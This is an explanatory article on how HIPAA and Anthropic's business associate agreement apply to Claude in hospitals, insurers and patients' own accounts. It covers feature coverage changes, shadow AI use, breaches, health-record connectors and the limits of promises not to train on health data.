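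Google's cloud also has two versions of the service, one managed by Google and one by Anthropic. For the Google-managed version, the customer needs Google's BAA, which Google Cloud says covers only the products on a published list. Google Cloud tells customers to accept the BAA and keep PHI out of products it doesn't cover. Anthropic offers ZDR on request for the version it manages, but names only its own API and Foundry as places where HIPAA readiness applies.

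The 30-day rule for Covered Models applies on every platform. On Bedrock and the service Google manages, the retained data stay within the cloud provider's environment.

### How coverage changed from 2024 to late 2026

Anthropic's BAA began as an agreement for developers who used the API with zero retention. In the January 2024 version, which a customer published, Anthropic promised to use only the minimum PHI necessary, but it could rely on the customer's instructions to determine that minimum. Anthropic said in 2024 that if it widened the offer, it would concentrate on products for businesses. It has never extended the BAA to a consumer plan.

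Anthropic extended BAA coverage to Enterprise chat on 2 December 2025, about six weeks before the launch on 11 January 2026. Customers with an older BAA must sign a new one to add the Enterprise plan.

On 1 April 2026 Anthropic changed the terms for developers. BAAs accepted after that date can cover API features without ZDR if the organisation is set up for HIPAA. Two customers with BAAs can therefore have different coverage for the same feature, depending on when they signed.

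Three weeks later, Anthropic's list of covered features was quite different from today's. The BAA did not cover Cowork at all, and it covered Claude Code only in the terminal and with ZDR. It excluded computer use through the API, which it now covers. The list did not mention Foundry, but it did include skills.

Anthropic has since removed skills from the features covered by the BAA, apparently around mid-July. nocode.tech, a trade blog, still listed skills as covered after self-service activation began on 14 July, but Steinlin found them excluded in the guide dated 16 July. The help page may have lagged behind the guide. An insurer that approved a skill for use with PHI in the spring may therefore now be using it outside the BAA, unless someone has rechecked the list.

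The configuration for Claude Code and Cowork is the latest addition. Anthropic probably introduced it in September 2026 or later, because Steinlin describes product changes from that month and still reports that no setting could bring Cowork under the BAA. He also warns that Claude Docs, Slides and Design now appear inside ordinary conversations, without a separate tab to alert users. This is less of a concern for Docs and Slides, which Anthropic's current list shows as disabled for HIPAA-ready organisations. Cowork is still outside the BAA wherever the customer has not applied the extra configuration.

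### An insurer reviews a request for a lung biopsy

Anthropic's prior authorisation skill comes with a sample case in which a doctor asks a health insurer to approve a CT-guided needle biopsy of a small nodule in a member's right lung. Before deciding, the insurer's reviewer must confirm that the doctor is a registered provider, check the diagnosis and procedure codes, find the coverage rule, and see whether the member's file meets it.

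The insurer can find the Medicare rule without sending any information about the member. According to its documentation, the *CMS Coverage Connector* runs on a server at deepsense.ai, which Anthropic names as a partner. Users don't need to log in. Claude can search by keyword, document type, and state or regional Medicare contractor, and retrieve the policy's text. A search for "lung biopsy" in Texas contains no PHI, so the insurer needs no BAA with the server's operator. The same is true of looking up a diagnosis code or the doctor's registration number on its own.

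The reviewer should still be careful about which conversation she uses for the lookup. Claude chooses the search terms, and if the member's file is already in the conversation, the query could include a name or member number. She can avoid this by looking up the policy in a fresh conversation and copying the text across. The connector covers Medicare Part B, which pays for outpatient care, but not the policies of private insurers, Medicaid or Medicare Advantage, the private plans people can choose instead of standard Medicare. An insurer that applies its own criteria has to supply them.

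Suppose an outside records company holds the member's scans and clinic notes, and the insurer has a connector to its system. To fetch her lung scans, Claude has to send the company a request for them along with her name, member number, or another identifier. Together, these are PHI, and Anthropic's BAA does not cover sending them. The records company needs its own BAA with the insurer. It probably has one, since it already stores the records, but the insurer should check that the agreement allows requests made through Claude.

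Whether the BAA covers the file that comes back is less clear. For Enterprise chat, Anthropic excludes "sending data to 3rd parties", which suggests that the BAA still protects the scans once they are in the conversation. But Anthropic also tells customers to process PHI only through covered features, which do not include connectors. A cautious reviewer would download the file from the records system and upload it to the chat herself.

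The prior authorisation skill would do most of this work in one run. According to Anthropic's *Prior Authorization Review Skill*, it prompts the user for the request form, clinical notes, imaging reports and laboratory results. It checks the doctor and the codes, searches for the coverage policy, and compares the patient's details with the criteria. It then recommends approving the request, denying it or holding it for more information, and drafts a letter to the provider. Anthropic says this cuts the time per review from between 30 and 60 minutes to under five. Anthropic's *How to use the Prior Auth Review sample skill with Claude* presents the skill as a starting point for customers to adapt, with a human reviewer verifying the results.

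The skill can't do its job without the patient's file, which has to stay out of skills because the BAA doesn't cover them. They are off by default, and an Owner who turns them on does not change their coverage. Other routes are no better:

- In Claude Code and Cowork, the extra configuration leaves skills uncovered. It also disables fetching web pages, which the skill does to check procedure codes.
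- In a HIPAA-ready API organisation, Anthropic blocks both skills and web fetch.

The insurer can get much of the same help from features that the BAA does cover. It can create a project in chat with its coverage criteria and a written checklist. The reviewer can upload the member's documents to the project, and Claude can compare them with the criteria and draft a recommendation. The insurer loses the skill's ready-made steps and has to write and test its own instructions. It would have had to test the skill for accuracy anyway, because the Implementation Guide requires that for claims processing, which is closely related to reviewing a prior authorisation.

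Anthropic's January announcement gave providers and insurers three new connectors and two new skills, and its BAA covers none of the five today. This matters little for the connectors, which work without patient details, and the FHIR skill can also help developers write software without a real patient's file. But the prior authorisation skill needs PHI, and the BAA covers no way of using it with PHI. The launch promise of HIPAA-ready checks on patient records may have fitted that skill better in the spring, when the BAA still covered skills. The promise now holds for documents that a reviewer puts into an ordinary Enterprise chat, which the BAA could already cover before the launch.

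## How can patients' privacy fail even when a hospital has signed the agreement?

A BAA lets a hospital send patient records to Anthropic. Patients can still lose privacy if an employee makes a mistake or hackers steal the records. Some uses of the records that would surprise patients are also legal.

### What a hospital may do without asking the patient

A hospital needs no authorisation to use or share patients' information for treatment, payment or health care operations, and these categories are wider than their names suggest. HHS counts staff training, customer service, fundraising for the hospital and the sale of its assets as operations. Payment includes reviewing whether a treatment was medically necessary and giving limited information to credit reporting agencies. A hospital may ask for consent to such uses but doesn't have to. Patients can ask it to restrict them, and it can generally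 refuse, although it must keep to any restriction it accepts.

Suppose a patient tells her doctor how much she drinks, and the doctor writes it in the visit note. The billing department uploads the note to an Enterprise chat so that Claude can suggest billing codes. HIPAA counts this as payment, the BAA applies, and the Implementation Guide allows billing work if the hospital meets the guide's conditions. The hospital must give patients a notice of how it may use their information, but few people who read "payment" there would think of an AI company. The patient may be dismayed to learn of this even though nobody broke a rule.

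The main limit on such uses is the "minimum necessary" standard. According to HHS's *Minimum Necessary Requirement*, a hospital must take reasonable steps to limit the PHI it uses or shares to what the purpose requires. It must decide which staff need which kinds of information. If some need entire medical records, the hospital must state and justify this in its policies. Routine disclosures can follow a standard protocol, but the hospital must review unusual ones individually. The billing clerk should therefore upload only the visit note. EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) describes the limit as allowing only "strictly necessary" use, which is tougher than HHS's "reasonable steps".

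The standard also binds business associates, as the regulation's text in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations* shows. In practice, much depends on the hospital, because its employees choose which files to upload.

An exception covers records that a health care provider requests or receives for treatment, so a specialist can get a patient's whole file. Anthropic is not a health care provider, so the exception, as worded, does not seem to cover a doctor who uploads the whole file to Claude, even to treat the patient.

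### Staff put records into their own accounts

A hospital may have enabled HIPAA coverage on its Enterprise plan, but one of its nurses may prefer the Claude Pro account on her phone. If she pastes in a discharge summary and asks for a plain-language version, she sends the summary to Anthropic without a BAA, because the hospital's BAA covers only its own Claude organisation.

The hospital is responsible under HIPAA because the nurse was doing its work. It must notify the patient and HHS unless it can rebut the presumption of a breach, perhaps by showing that the nurse deleted the chat promptly and nobody else saw it. If the breach affects fewer than 500 people, the hospital has until 60 days after the end of the calendar year to report it to HHS, according to HHS's *Change Healthcare Cybersecurity Incident Frequently Asked Questions*.

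Anthropic probably wouldn't know that the text was a hospital's PHI, so it could use HIPAA's defence for unwitting vendors. The hospital may not know either, because the chat doesn't appear in the logs of its Enterprise account. Meanwhile, Anthropic's consumer terms govern what the company may do with the summary.

Surveys suggest many health workers use AI tools their employers haven't approved. Wolters Kluwer Health, a publisher that sells clinical AI tools, surveyed 518 health professionals in December 2025. Fierce Healthcare's *57% of healthcare professionals have encountered or used unauthorized AI tools* reports that 17% admitted using an unauthorised tool (15% of doctors and 19% of administrators). Another 40% had come across such tools at their organisation. One in ten respondents had used an unauthorised tool for direct patient care.

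Among the providers in the Wolters Kluwer (2026) survey who had used unapproved tools, 45% said their main reason was a faster workflow and 24% said better functionality. Those percentages are probably based on only a few dozen people, and the company has a commercial interest in persuading hospitals to buy approved tools. Still, the answers suggest that a ban alone won't work if the approved tool is slow or awkward.

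Black Book Market Research asked a broader question and found higher use. In its survey of 136 front-line staff, 58% had used a generic AI tool such as ChatGPT, Copilot or Gemini for work in the past month, and 39% used one at least weekly, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Shadow AI goes ‘mainstream’ in healthcare*. Common tasks included writing letters and portal messages to patients and summarising clinical information, which are hard to do without patient details. But the published figures don't measure how many people entered PHI or used Claude.

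### An administrator switches on an uncovered feature

HIPAA customers can still use some features that the BAA doesn't cover, and an administrator who is trying to be careful can expose PHI through one of them. Suppose a hospital has applied the extra configuration that brings Cowork under its BAA. To monitor how staff use Cowork, its IT department sends activity records to an outside monitoring company through OpenTelemetry, a technical standard for such data.

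Anthropic warns in its coverage list that these records include the content of Cowork sessions by default. When an employee asks Cowork to summarise a patient's file, details from the file may also reach the monitoring company. The BAA covers the session but not the export. The IT department can exclude the content if it knows about the default.

The export may be lawful if the monitoring company has its own BAA with the hospital and receives no more PHI than it needs. Without that BAA, the hospital has repeated the mistake Oregon Health & Science University made with its cloud server. Anthropic says the customer is responsible for exported data. The hospital is probably responsible under HIPAA too, since it chose where to send the data.

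Responsibility is harder to assign when the data go only to Anthropic. Claude Code has a "fast mode", still in research preview, which the BAA does not cover. It is off until an Owner turns it on, but applying the HIPAA configuration doesn't turn it off. A hospital whose programmers already used fast mode could therefore apply the configuration, assume Claude Code was now safe for PHI, and continue handling PHI outside the BAA's coverage.

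In that case the hospital has ignored Anthropic's instructions, and it may lose its contractual protection for the data under the clause Steinlin describes. But Anthropic would still be the hospital's business associate, and probably answerable to HHS for keeping the records secure, whatever its contract says about fast mode.

### De-identified records leave HIPAA

A hospital can also give up control of patient data deliberately. For example, it might remove the identifiers from 50,000 discharge summaries and supply them to a company that studies drug use. If the hospital has met HIPAA's de-identification standard, it doesn't need to ask the patients. The company could then resell the summaries or train an AI model on them, and the patients would have no right under HIPAA to object.

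Geoghegan told CyberScoop that there are generally no comprehensive federal limits on selling data that HIPAA doesn't cover to third parties such as data brokers. She was discussing consumers' health data, but the same applies to de-identified hospital records. A hospital that wants to stop a recipient from reselling the records or trying to identify patients has to put those restrictions in its contract with the recipient.

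The hospital is responsible for removing the identifiers properly. If it fails, the data are still PHI, and sharing them may be a breach. A nurse who deletes the patient's name from a summary but leaves the date of admission has not met the standard, because exact treatment dates are also on the list of identifiers. Details in free text, such as an unusual job or a widely reported accident, can also identify a patient.

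Experienced technology companies make such mistakes too. EPIC describes a case in which Google, working with partners to train AI, had a process for removing identifying information from X-rays, but its team overlooked images that showed patients' jewellery. EPIC also argues that training a model on a hospital's data necessarily increases the number of people who could gain access to PHI.

Before accepting Anthropic's BAA, a hospital should check whether it lets the company de-identify PHI for its own purposes.

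### A contractor is hacked

The largest known breach of US health data happened at a company already bound by HIPAA. Change Healthcare, a unit of the insurer UnitedHealth Group, processes medical claims and payments for providers and insurers. In February 2024 it suffered a ransomware attack, in which criminals typically lock a company's files and demand money. The attack disrupted billing nationwide and directly threatened patient care, according to HHS (2024).

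Change filed its breach report with HHS on 19 July 2024 and listed 500 people affected, a placeholder that is the smallest number that gets a breach onto HHS's public list. The HIPAA Journal reported that the official count had reached 192.7 million by August 2025, up from an earlier estimate of 190 million. This is more than half the US population. UnitedHealth called the new figure final, according to PYMNTS's *US Health Dept Says UnitedHealth Hack Impacted 192.7 Million Consumers’ Data*.

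HHS opened investigations of Change and UnitedHealth, and said its interest in the providers and insurers they worked with was secondary. But those organisations still had duties to their own patients and members. HHS says a covered entity is ultimately responsible for making sure that the people affected are told, even when the breach happened at a contractor. The covered entity can delegate the task, and UnitedHealth offered to send the notices for its customers. Before Change had formally notified those customers, HHS said their 60-day period for telling people would not start until they had the information they needed. Patients could therefore wait well over 60 days after the attack to learn whether it had exposed their data.

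The same rules would apply if hackers stole a hospital's chats from Anthropic. The company would have to notify the hospital and, as far as possible, identify each patient affected. HHS could investigate both organisations. A hospital can limit the damage by setting a short retention period for its Enterprise chats, so that Anthropic holds fewer of them when a breach happens.

### What the agreement still does for patients

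A BAA is much better for patients than no BAA. If the nurse had used the hospital's Enterprise chat for the discharge summary, the BAA would have limited what Anthropic could do with the summary and required Anthropic to report any breach to the hospital.

HHS confirms that the contract generally can't let Anthropic do what the Privacy Rule forbids the hospital to do. For example, a hospital may not sell a patient's record to an advertiser without her authorisation, so it can't let Anthropic do so either.

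HHS can also penalise Anthropic directly, even if the hospital is reluctant to complain about a supplier. Civil fines rise with the degree of fault and are heaviest for wilful neglect that the organisation fails to correct. States can act too. Nebraska's attorney general sued over the Change Healthcare breach, which he says exposed the information of nearly half the state's residents. A court has allowed the case to proceed.

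Some hospitals may soon need to revise their BAAs because of HHS's November 2026 revision of the Privacy Rule. Pennic reports that HHS is allowing extra time to amend qualifying agreements. According to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by GAO, Congress's audit office, HHS says the changes will promote the sharing of PHI for care coordination while continuing to protect it. More organisations may therefore lawfully see patients' records.

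Fines and breach notices come after the harm, so prevention depends mostly on the Security Rule. Bourque's *HIPAA Security Rule Amendments Now Projected for July 2027* (2026) explains that HHS proposed a stricter version in January 2025 because reported breaches affecting 500 or more people had risen sharply between 2018 and 2023. The government's regulatory agenda now lists the proposal as a "long-term action", according to McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026). Clark Hill's *HHS Moves HIPAA Security Rule Overhaul to Long-Term Agenda* (2026) notes that the July 2027 target for the final text is only a planning estimate.

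## What happens when a patient connects medical records to Claude?

A BAA protects the patient records that a hospital gives to Anthropic. If a patient connects the same records to Claude from her own account, no BAA applies, and HIPAA usually stops protecting her copy before it reaches Anthropic.

Suppose a woman with diabetes has used two hospitals over the past three years. She wants to know how her A1C, a measure of average blood sugar, has changed, but each hospital's website shows only its own tests. She has a Claude Pro account and connects her records through HealthEx. Once Claude has answered her question, three kinds of organisation hold her A1C results:

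| Holder | What it has | Main terms | Does HIPAA apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hospitals | Their own original records | HIPAA and each hospital's privacy notice | Yes |
| HealthEx | A combined record from both hospitals | HealthEx's own terms and privacy policy | Probably not |
| Anthropic | The results Claude fetched for the chat | Anthropic's consumer terms and privacy policies | No |

### From the hospitals to HealthEx

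She first enables the HealthEx connector in Claude. HealthEx checks her identity using biometrics and a government ID, and she then links her logins for the two hospitals' patient portals. HealthEx (2026) said at the launch that setup takes minutes and that the service can gather records from more than 50,000 care provider organisations.

HealthEx collects records through the interfaces that providers maintain for patient access and through TEFCA, a federal framework for exchanging health records nationwide. In September 2025, HealthEx (2025) announced that patients could use TEFCA to get their records in real time from providers that run Epic, a widely used records system. Some people may no longer need the portal step, since in July 2026 HealthEx (2026) described finding a person's records automatically after verifying their identity.

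The hospitals can't easily refuse. HIPAA gives patients a right of access to their records, and the 21st Century Cures Act prohibits "information blocking", which means interfering with access to electronic health information without a recognised exception. Future of Privacy Forum's *The New(ish) Architecture of Consumer Health and Artificial Intelligence* reports more than 1,600 complaints of information blocking to the federal portal as of February 2026. A patient can also ask a hospital to send her records unencrypted for convenience. HHS says the hospital is then not responsible if someone intercepts them on the way to the app, although the hospital may want to warn her of the risk first.

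The legal position changes when the results arrive at HealthEx. Under HHS's guidance, an app is a business associate if it handles data on the hospital's behalf, but HealthEx is collecting the results for the patient. HHS adds that helping a patient get her records doesn't by itself make an app a business associate, even if the app has to accept terms of use for the hospital's interface, so the hospital needs no BAA with it. The company that supplies the hospital's records software isn't liable for what the app later does, unless it provides the app on the hospital's behalf.

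HealthEx (legally HDX Labs, Inc., according to PromptArmor's *HealthEx Connector Risk*) describes its encryption as "consistent with HIPAA privacy and security standards". A company can follow those standards without being subject to the law, so the phrase doesn't give patients any rights under HIPAA. Guava, which also gives individuals access to their records through TEFCA, says explicitly that HIPAA doesn't apply to this service in its consumer app but does apply to its work for clinics, where it is a business associate.

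HealthEx probably has a similar split, because it also offers its service to organisations that want to give their patients or members AI-based health information. A person who reaches HealthEx through her insurer's app might therefore have HIPAA protection that the Claude subscriber lacks, depending on whether HealthEx is acting for the insurer.

HealthEx now has a more complete record of the patient than either hospital. In July it said it updates records in the background as new visits, results and prescriptions come in. If she sees a psychiatrist at one of the hospitals next year, the visit could appear in HealthEx's copy without her doing anything more. HealthEx didn't give a retention period in either of its 2026 announcements, so she should look for one in its privacy policy before connecting.

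### From HealthEx to Claude

When she asks about her A1C, Claude sends a request to HealthEx's server using MCP, the same connector standard that organisations use. Anthropic's directory entry for the connector, *HealthEx*, lists nine tools that Claude can call. Seven fetch specific types of information, with one each for medications, lab results, vital signs, allergies, immunisations, conditions and care plans. The other two fetch health records in general and search the data.

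Amol Avasare, a product lead at Anthropic, told Kahn that Claude requests only the categories of records most likely to matter for the question. If it isn't clear what is relevant, Claude can ask the user whether to look further back in her history. For the A1C question, it would probably request her lab results but not her vaccination records.

This helps protect the patient's privacy by reducing the data Anthropic receives, but it can also make Claude's answers worse. Steroid tablets, for example, can raise blood sugar. If Claude fetches her lab results without her medication list, it may accurately describe a rise in her A1C but miss the most likely cause.

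The results that HealthEx returns become part of her conversation with Claude, and Anthropic's consumer terms apply to them. Anthropic's *Consumer Health Data Privacy Policy* (2026), a supplement for residents of Washington and states with similar laws, took effect the day after the launch. It allows Anthropic to use the data to run the connection, investigate fraud and misuse, meet legal obligations and, in aggregated form, develop and improve its services. The promise not to train models on health data is separate. HIPAA doesn't apply to Anthropic's copy because the company isn't working for either hospital.

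The patient also has to trust two companies, neither of which takes responsibility for the other. In its directory entry, Anthropic advises users to connect only to developers they trust, because it can't verify that a developer's tools will work as intended or stay the same. This may be standard wording, but it fits poorly with the launch announcement, which described these connections as "private by design". NiaHealth, which makes another health connector for Claude and ChatGPT, warns in turn that it can't see or control what those services do with the data once a user has shared it.

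### A hospital's own Claude tool

Suppose that one of the hospitals builds an assistant on Claude and offers it in its patient portal. The patient types the same question, and the same model may answer it. But the hospital is now providing the tool, so Anthropic is the hospital's business associate and must have a BAA with it. Her results are still PHI when Anthropic processes them.

The hospital would probably have to build such a tool on the API, because the Implementation Guide reportedly rules out Claude Enterprise for direct interactions between patients and providers. It could use only the API features the BAA covers, which exclude connections to outside tools such as HealthEx's. So the assistant might have access to only that hospital's records, and it couldn't compare her A1C across both hospitals unless they already shared results.

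The patient can't get the same protection for her own account because Anthropic doesn't offer BAAs to individuals. Nirmal Vemanna of the data platform company Tealium says in MedCity News' *Privacy Expectations in Consumer AI Tools* that individuals also lack some security options that organisations can buy, such as managing their own encryption keys.

News reports have blurred this distinction. Bloomberg's launch-day story wrongly implied that HIPAA would protect consumers too. The Associated Press story *5 things you should consider before asking an AI chatbot* (Perrone, 2026) makes the opposite mistake by stating that HIPAA doesn't apply to companies that design chatbots. HIPAA doesn't cover a patient's own account, but it does apply to a chatbot company that processes records for a hospital.

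Some in the industry argue that patients are better off outside HIPAA. *The Higher Floor*, from the health technology company b.well, points out that HIPAA lets hospitals use and share much of their patients' data without consent, whereas consumer apps depend on consent. b.well has an interest in patients transferring their records to such apps, but the difference it describes is real. The woman with diabetes, for example, chose to send her A1C to Claude.

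But her consent is only useful if she understands what she agreed to. The Future of Privacy Forum warns that people moving their records may not know which protections apply, so their decision may not be informed. HIPAA gives her some protections even if she reads nothing, such as the requirement to notify her of a breach. For someone who wouldn't read two companies' terms, the hospital's tool is the safer choice.

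### Data from a phone

The Claude app reads Apple Health and Android's Health Connect on the user's phone, through the operating system's permissions, so it doesn't need an intermediary like HealthEx to collect records from hospitals first. But Claude's models run on Anthropic's servers, so the measurements Claude uses still leave the phone.

According to Anthropic's *Use Claude with iOS apps*, Claude can read six groups of data from Apple Health: activity, workouts, vital signs, body measurements, sleep and nutrition. It can't add or change entries. Doctors' notes and laboratory results aren't on the list, so a user who wants to discuss those has to share them another way, such as by connecting HealthEx or Function or uploading a file.

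When Claude first requests health data, the iPhone shows Apple's permission screen, where the user chooses which types to share. She might allow sleep data but refuse weight. Apple's *Health App & Privacy* explains that outside apps must give a reason for requesting the data and have a privacy policy covering its use. Apple tells users to read that policy before they agree, since what happens to the data after that depends on the app's maker.

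HIPAA usually never applied to this kind of data. A heart rate that a woman's watch records for her own use isn't PHI, because no covered entity or business associate holds it. If her cardiologist downloads the same reading into her medical file, that copy becomes PHI, but the one on her phone does not.

Like HealthEx, Function connects to Claude over a network, but it arranges lab tests for its customers instead of gathering their existing records from hospitals. Whether HIPAA binds Function depends on how it bills and whom it works for. Either way, a customer who sends her Function results to her own Claude account creates a copy that HIPAA doesn't cover.

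### What disconnecting does

Users who have opted in can change Claude's permissions or disconnect at any time. HealthEx lets them set permissions by category, so the woman with diabetes could share her lab results but not her doctors' notes.

These controls work well for data that Claude hasn't yet fetched, but Anthropic doesn't say that disconnecting removes results from existing conversations. Its iOS help page says that Claude's use of tools stays in the conversation history. So if the woman disconnects HealthEx the day after asking about her A1C, she should expect the figures to remain in that chat.

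Something similar happens further back along the path. MyChart, a patient portal, tells users that an app whose access they revoke gets no new information but may keep what it already has. To have that deleted, they must contact the app's maker. A patient who wants to withdraw completely has several things to do:

1. Disconnect HealthEx in Claude's settings, and revoke Claude's access in HealthEx as well. Privacy International's *Claude*, a guide to the app's settings, recommends checking both ends of any connection.
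2. Delete the Claude conversations that contain health data. Anthropic's retention periods determine how long deleted chats stay on its systems.
3. Delete any health details that Claude has saved to its memory.
4. Revoke HealthEx's access to hospital records, and ask HealthEx to delete its copy.

For Apple Health, the first step is simpler. The user changes Claude's permissions in the Health section of the iPhone's settings but still has to delete old chats separately. Anthropic's health data policy also says that people may be entitled to request deletion, depending on the law that applies to them.

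The third step has become more important since the launch. In January, HealthEx said that connected health data was not "stored in Claude's memory", the feature that carries details from one conversation to another. That is still the default, but users can now turn on a setting called "Include sensitive topics in memory", after which Claude may remember health details from their chats.

TechRepublic's *Claude Memory Now Follows You Into Cowork* (2026) reports that on 25 August Anthropic began sharing the same memory between Chat and Cowork, its tool for multi-step tasks. A patient who lets Claude remember health topics can't keep them out of Cowork without also turning memory off in Chat. If she uses Cowork for her job, Claude could use what she told it about her diabetes in a work task.

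Leaving sensitive topics off doesn't entirely prevent this carry-over. A separate setting lets Claude search earlier conversations, so an old A1C result could come up again even if Claude never saved it to memory. Patients who want Claude to treat each health question separately can turn off that search too, or delete the chat when they finish.

Perrone reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic say they keep health information separate from other data. OpenAI has a dedicated health area in ChatGPT, but Anthropic's help page describes health charts that appear in ordinary conversations. The only clear separation it describes is exclusion from memory by default. Anthropic may separate the data internally, but users shouldn't assume that a health chat is kept separate from the rest of their account.

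### Availability since January

The four connections are still aimed at a small group of users. The Apple Health link reached iPhones later in January, about two weeks after ChatGPT Health launched, according to MacRumors' *Claude AI iPhone App Can Now Connect to Apple Health*. In the autumn, Anthropic still described its Apple Health features as a beta for US subscribers to Pro and Max. Anthropic's *Use Claude with Android apps* also describes Health Connect as a beta for those two plans.

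HealthEx said in January that users would later be able to book appointments, find doctors who accept their insurance and refill prescriptions. Anthropic's directory still listed the HealthEx connector in November, but judging by their names, its nine tools only retrieve or search information, so those functions don't seem to have reached Claude yet.

The main improvement is that patients have more control over HealthEx's side of the connection. In July the company introduced HealthEx Wallet, a web app where people can see where they have shared their records and revoke access. The app also shows inactive connections, so a patient can see which companies received her records in the past if she wants to ask them to delete the data. HealthEx opened it first to people who arrive through its partners, with a waiting list for others.

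Apps other than Claude also use HealthEx. CMS's *HealthEx*, a July page from the federal agency that runs Medicare, lists Microsoft Copilot Health and WHOOP, a maker of fitness trackers, as apps that use its technology. The page doesn't mention Claude, though the November directory entry shows that the connector was still available. A patient who uses several of these services could have a copy of the same lab result at each, under different terms.

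### The case for connecting, and the case against

The strongest practical argument for the feature is that medical records are scattered. Without it, the woman with diabetes could download files from two portals, find the A1C results and line them up herself, but many people wouldn't manage that before a short appointment. Robert Wachter, a medical technology expert at the University of California, San Francisco, told Perrone that "the alternative often is nothing, or the patient winging it". He thinks people can get useful information from these tools if they use them responsibly.

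In HealthEx's announcement, Michael Downs, an early user recovering from quadruple bypass surgery, said Claude gave him information about symptoms, drug interactions and movement precautions, and helped him prepare for follow-up appointments. Companies usually pick satisfied customers for press releases, so his experience shows what the feature can do at its best, not how often it helps.

A connector can also be better for privacy than uploading a file. A patient in a hurry may upload her whole medical file to ask about one test, and the uploaded copy has no more protection under HIPAA than records fetched through the connector. If Claude uses the connector to fetch only her lab results, Anthropic receives less of her data. But HealthEx gets a combined record that it wouldn't have had if she had uploaded the file.

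It is less certain that answers based on records lead to better decisions. Perrone describes an Oxford University study conducted in 2024 with 1,300 participants. People who used chatbots to research hypothetical health conditions made no better decisions than those who used online searches or their own judgement. Yet when the researchers gave the chatbots complete written scenarios, the chatbots identified the condition 95% of the time.

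The participants often left out information that the chatbot needed, and they had trouble telling its good advice from its bad. Connected records could help with the first problem, since Claude can find a drug the patient forgot to mention. They don't obviously help with the second, and a wrong answer that quotes the patient's own test results may be more convincing. The study used models that are now old and didn't test connected records, so it doesn't show how well Claude does today.

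A model can also misinterpret medical records. The Future of Privacy Forum gives the example of off-label prescribing, in which a doctor prescribes an approved drug for a condition regulators haven't approved it for. This is common and often well supported by evidence, but a general-purpose model may flag it as a mistake. A patient who trusts the model over her doctor might then stop taking a drug she needs. Anthropic says it designed Claude to acknowledge uncertainty and refer users to health professionals, which reduces the risk if users consult them.

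Lloyd Minor, dean of Stanford's medical school, focuses on the loss of legal protection. He told Perrone that uploading a medical chart to a language model is "very different than handing it to a new doctor" because the privacy standards are completely different. Many people may reasonably accept that difference to get a clear explanation of a cholesterol result. They have more reason to hesitate over records of addiction treatment or an abortion, because a leak could do far more harm.

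Medical records can include information about people other than the patient. A doctor's note may record that a patient's mother had breast cancer or that her brother has a genetic disorder, and it names the staff who treated her. The patient can choose to share the note and later disconnect her records, but nobody asks her relatives for permission.

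## What does the promise not to train on health data cover?

Claude has to read the woman's A1C results to answer her question in a chat, but reading them doesn't change the model. If Anthropic also used them for training, it would adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that shape its answers to everyone, and the effect would outlast the chat.

Whether Anthropic may train on her results depends mainly on the type of account and how the results got into the chat. Its contract with organisations forbids training on their data, while its ordinary terms for individuals allow it unless the user opts out. The January announcement promises individuals more than those terms do, but only in a single sentence, and it doesn't define "health data".

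### The contract with hospitals and insurers

Anthropic makes its clearest commitment in the *Commercial Terms of Service*, which govern the API and the plans for organisations: "Anthropic may not train models on Customer Content from Services." Customer Content means everything the customer's staff submit and everything Claude returns. If a billing clerk uploads a visit note, the ban covers the note and the codes Claude suggests.

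A customer can lift the ban on training by switching on a setting, which a hospital is unlikely to do by accident. The setting enrols the customer in the Development Partner Program, and under the *Service Specific Terms* Anthropic may then train on what the customer submits.

Feedback is a bigger risk. When someone clicks the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it, according to the commercial version of its help page *Is my data used for model training?* (the page for consumer plans has the same title). Anthropic first unlinks the conversation from the user's and customer's IDs, but that doesn't remove the patient's name from a visit note. A clerk who clicks thumbs-up because Claude coded a visit well could be giving Anthropic an identifiable record.

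A hospital would have good grounds to object if Anthropic trained on that note. In the January 2024 version of the BAA, Anthropic agreed to use PHI "only in connection with fulfilling its duties and obligations" to the customer, and the BAA overrides the Commercial Terms where they conflict. Improving a model for everyone else is hard to describe as a duty to the hospital. The BAA also lets Anthropic use PHI for its own "proper management and administration", but training would be hard to justify on that basis too. Anthropic has since replaced that version, and the current text is not public. A hospital can avoid the dispute by having an Owner use the "Rate chats" setting to remove the rating buttons for the whole organisation.

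Spencer (2026), *Before You Put PHI Into Claude*, is one of the few detailed accounts of the current documents. Spencer reviewed the August 2026 BAA and the July Implementation Guide for BastionGPT, a competitor that sells health care organisations access to Claude and other models under its own BAA. He accepts that the Commercial Terms rule out training on PHI. But he reports that Anthropic can use limited amounts of customer content, including PHI, for safety controls, debugging and support, and can index and process PHI to tailor features to the customer it came from. Tailoring a search feature to a hospital's own files needn't involve training a model, but it is less clear whether "safety controls" includes training the systems that detect misuse.

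### The sentence from January

Individual subscribers have no such contract. Anthropic's promise to them is a sentence in the launch announcement, "We do not use users' health data to train models." It appears in the paragraph about the four health connections. Avasare, the Anthropic product lead, was also talking about people who connect records through HealthEx when he told Kahn that "their health data is never used for model training". This context suggests that the promise covers data arriving through those connections.

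News reports differed on what the promise covers. HLTH's *HealthEx and Anthropic Partner to Bring Personal Health Records Directly to Claude* (2026) limited it to data connected through HealthEx. SiliconANGLE applied it to health care data shared with the chatbot. Neowin's *Claude can now read your health data and give you personalized insights* (2026) gave the broadest version, reporting that Anthropic doesn't train on "health-related conversations". That would protect someone who types a question about a rash without having connected any health data.

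The narrower reading of Anthropic's sentence is safer, because the company's consumer help page on training makes no exception for health topics. The broader reading is still possible, since a description of a rash is health data in ordinary English.

Under the narrower reading, the promise may also exclude some health connectors. NiaHealth isn't one of the four services in the announcement, and it warns users that Claude or ChatGPT may train on information they share through it, depending on their settings. NiaHealth gives the same warning for both chatbots, so this is weak evidence of what Anthropic does, but it is a reason for patients not to assume that the January sentence covers every health app that works with Claude.

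### The consumer terms since August 2025

The general consumer terms apply to anything the January sentence doesn't cover. Those terms were once much stricter about training. In an earlier privacy policy, Anthropic wrote, "We will not use your Inputs or Outputs to train our models", with exceptions for conversations flagged for safety review, material that users reported, and users who had opted in.

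In August 2025 Anthropic reversed its default on training. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, reproduces the current clause, which lets Anthropic use what people put into Claude and what they get back for "training our models, unless you opt out of training through your account settings". Even after a user opts out, Anthropic will still train on material if the user gives feedback about it or if Anthropic's systems flag it for safety review.

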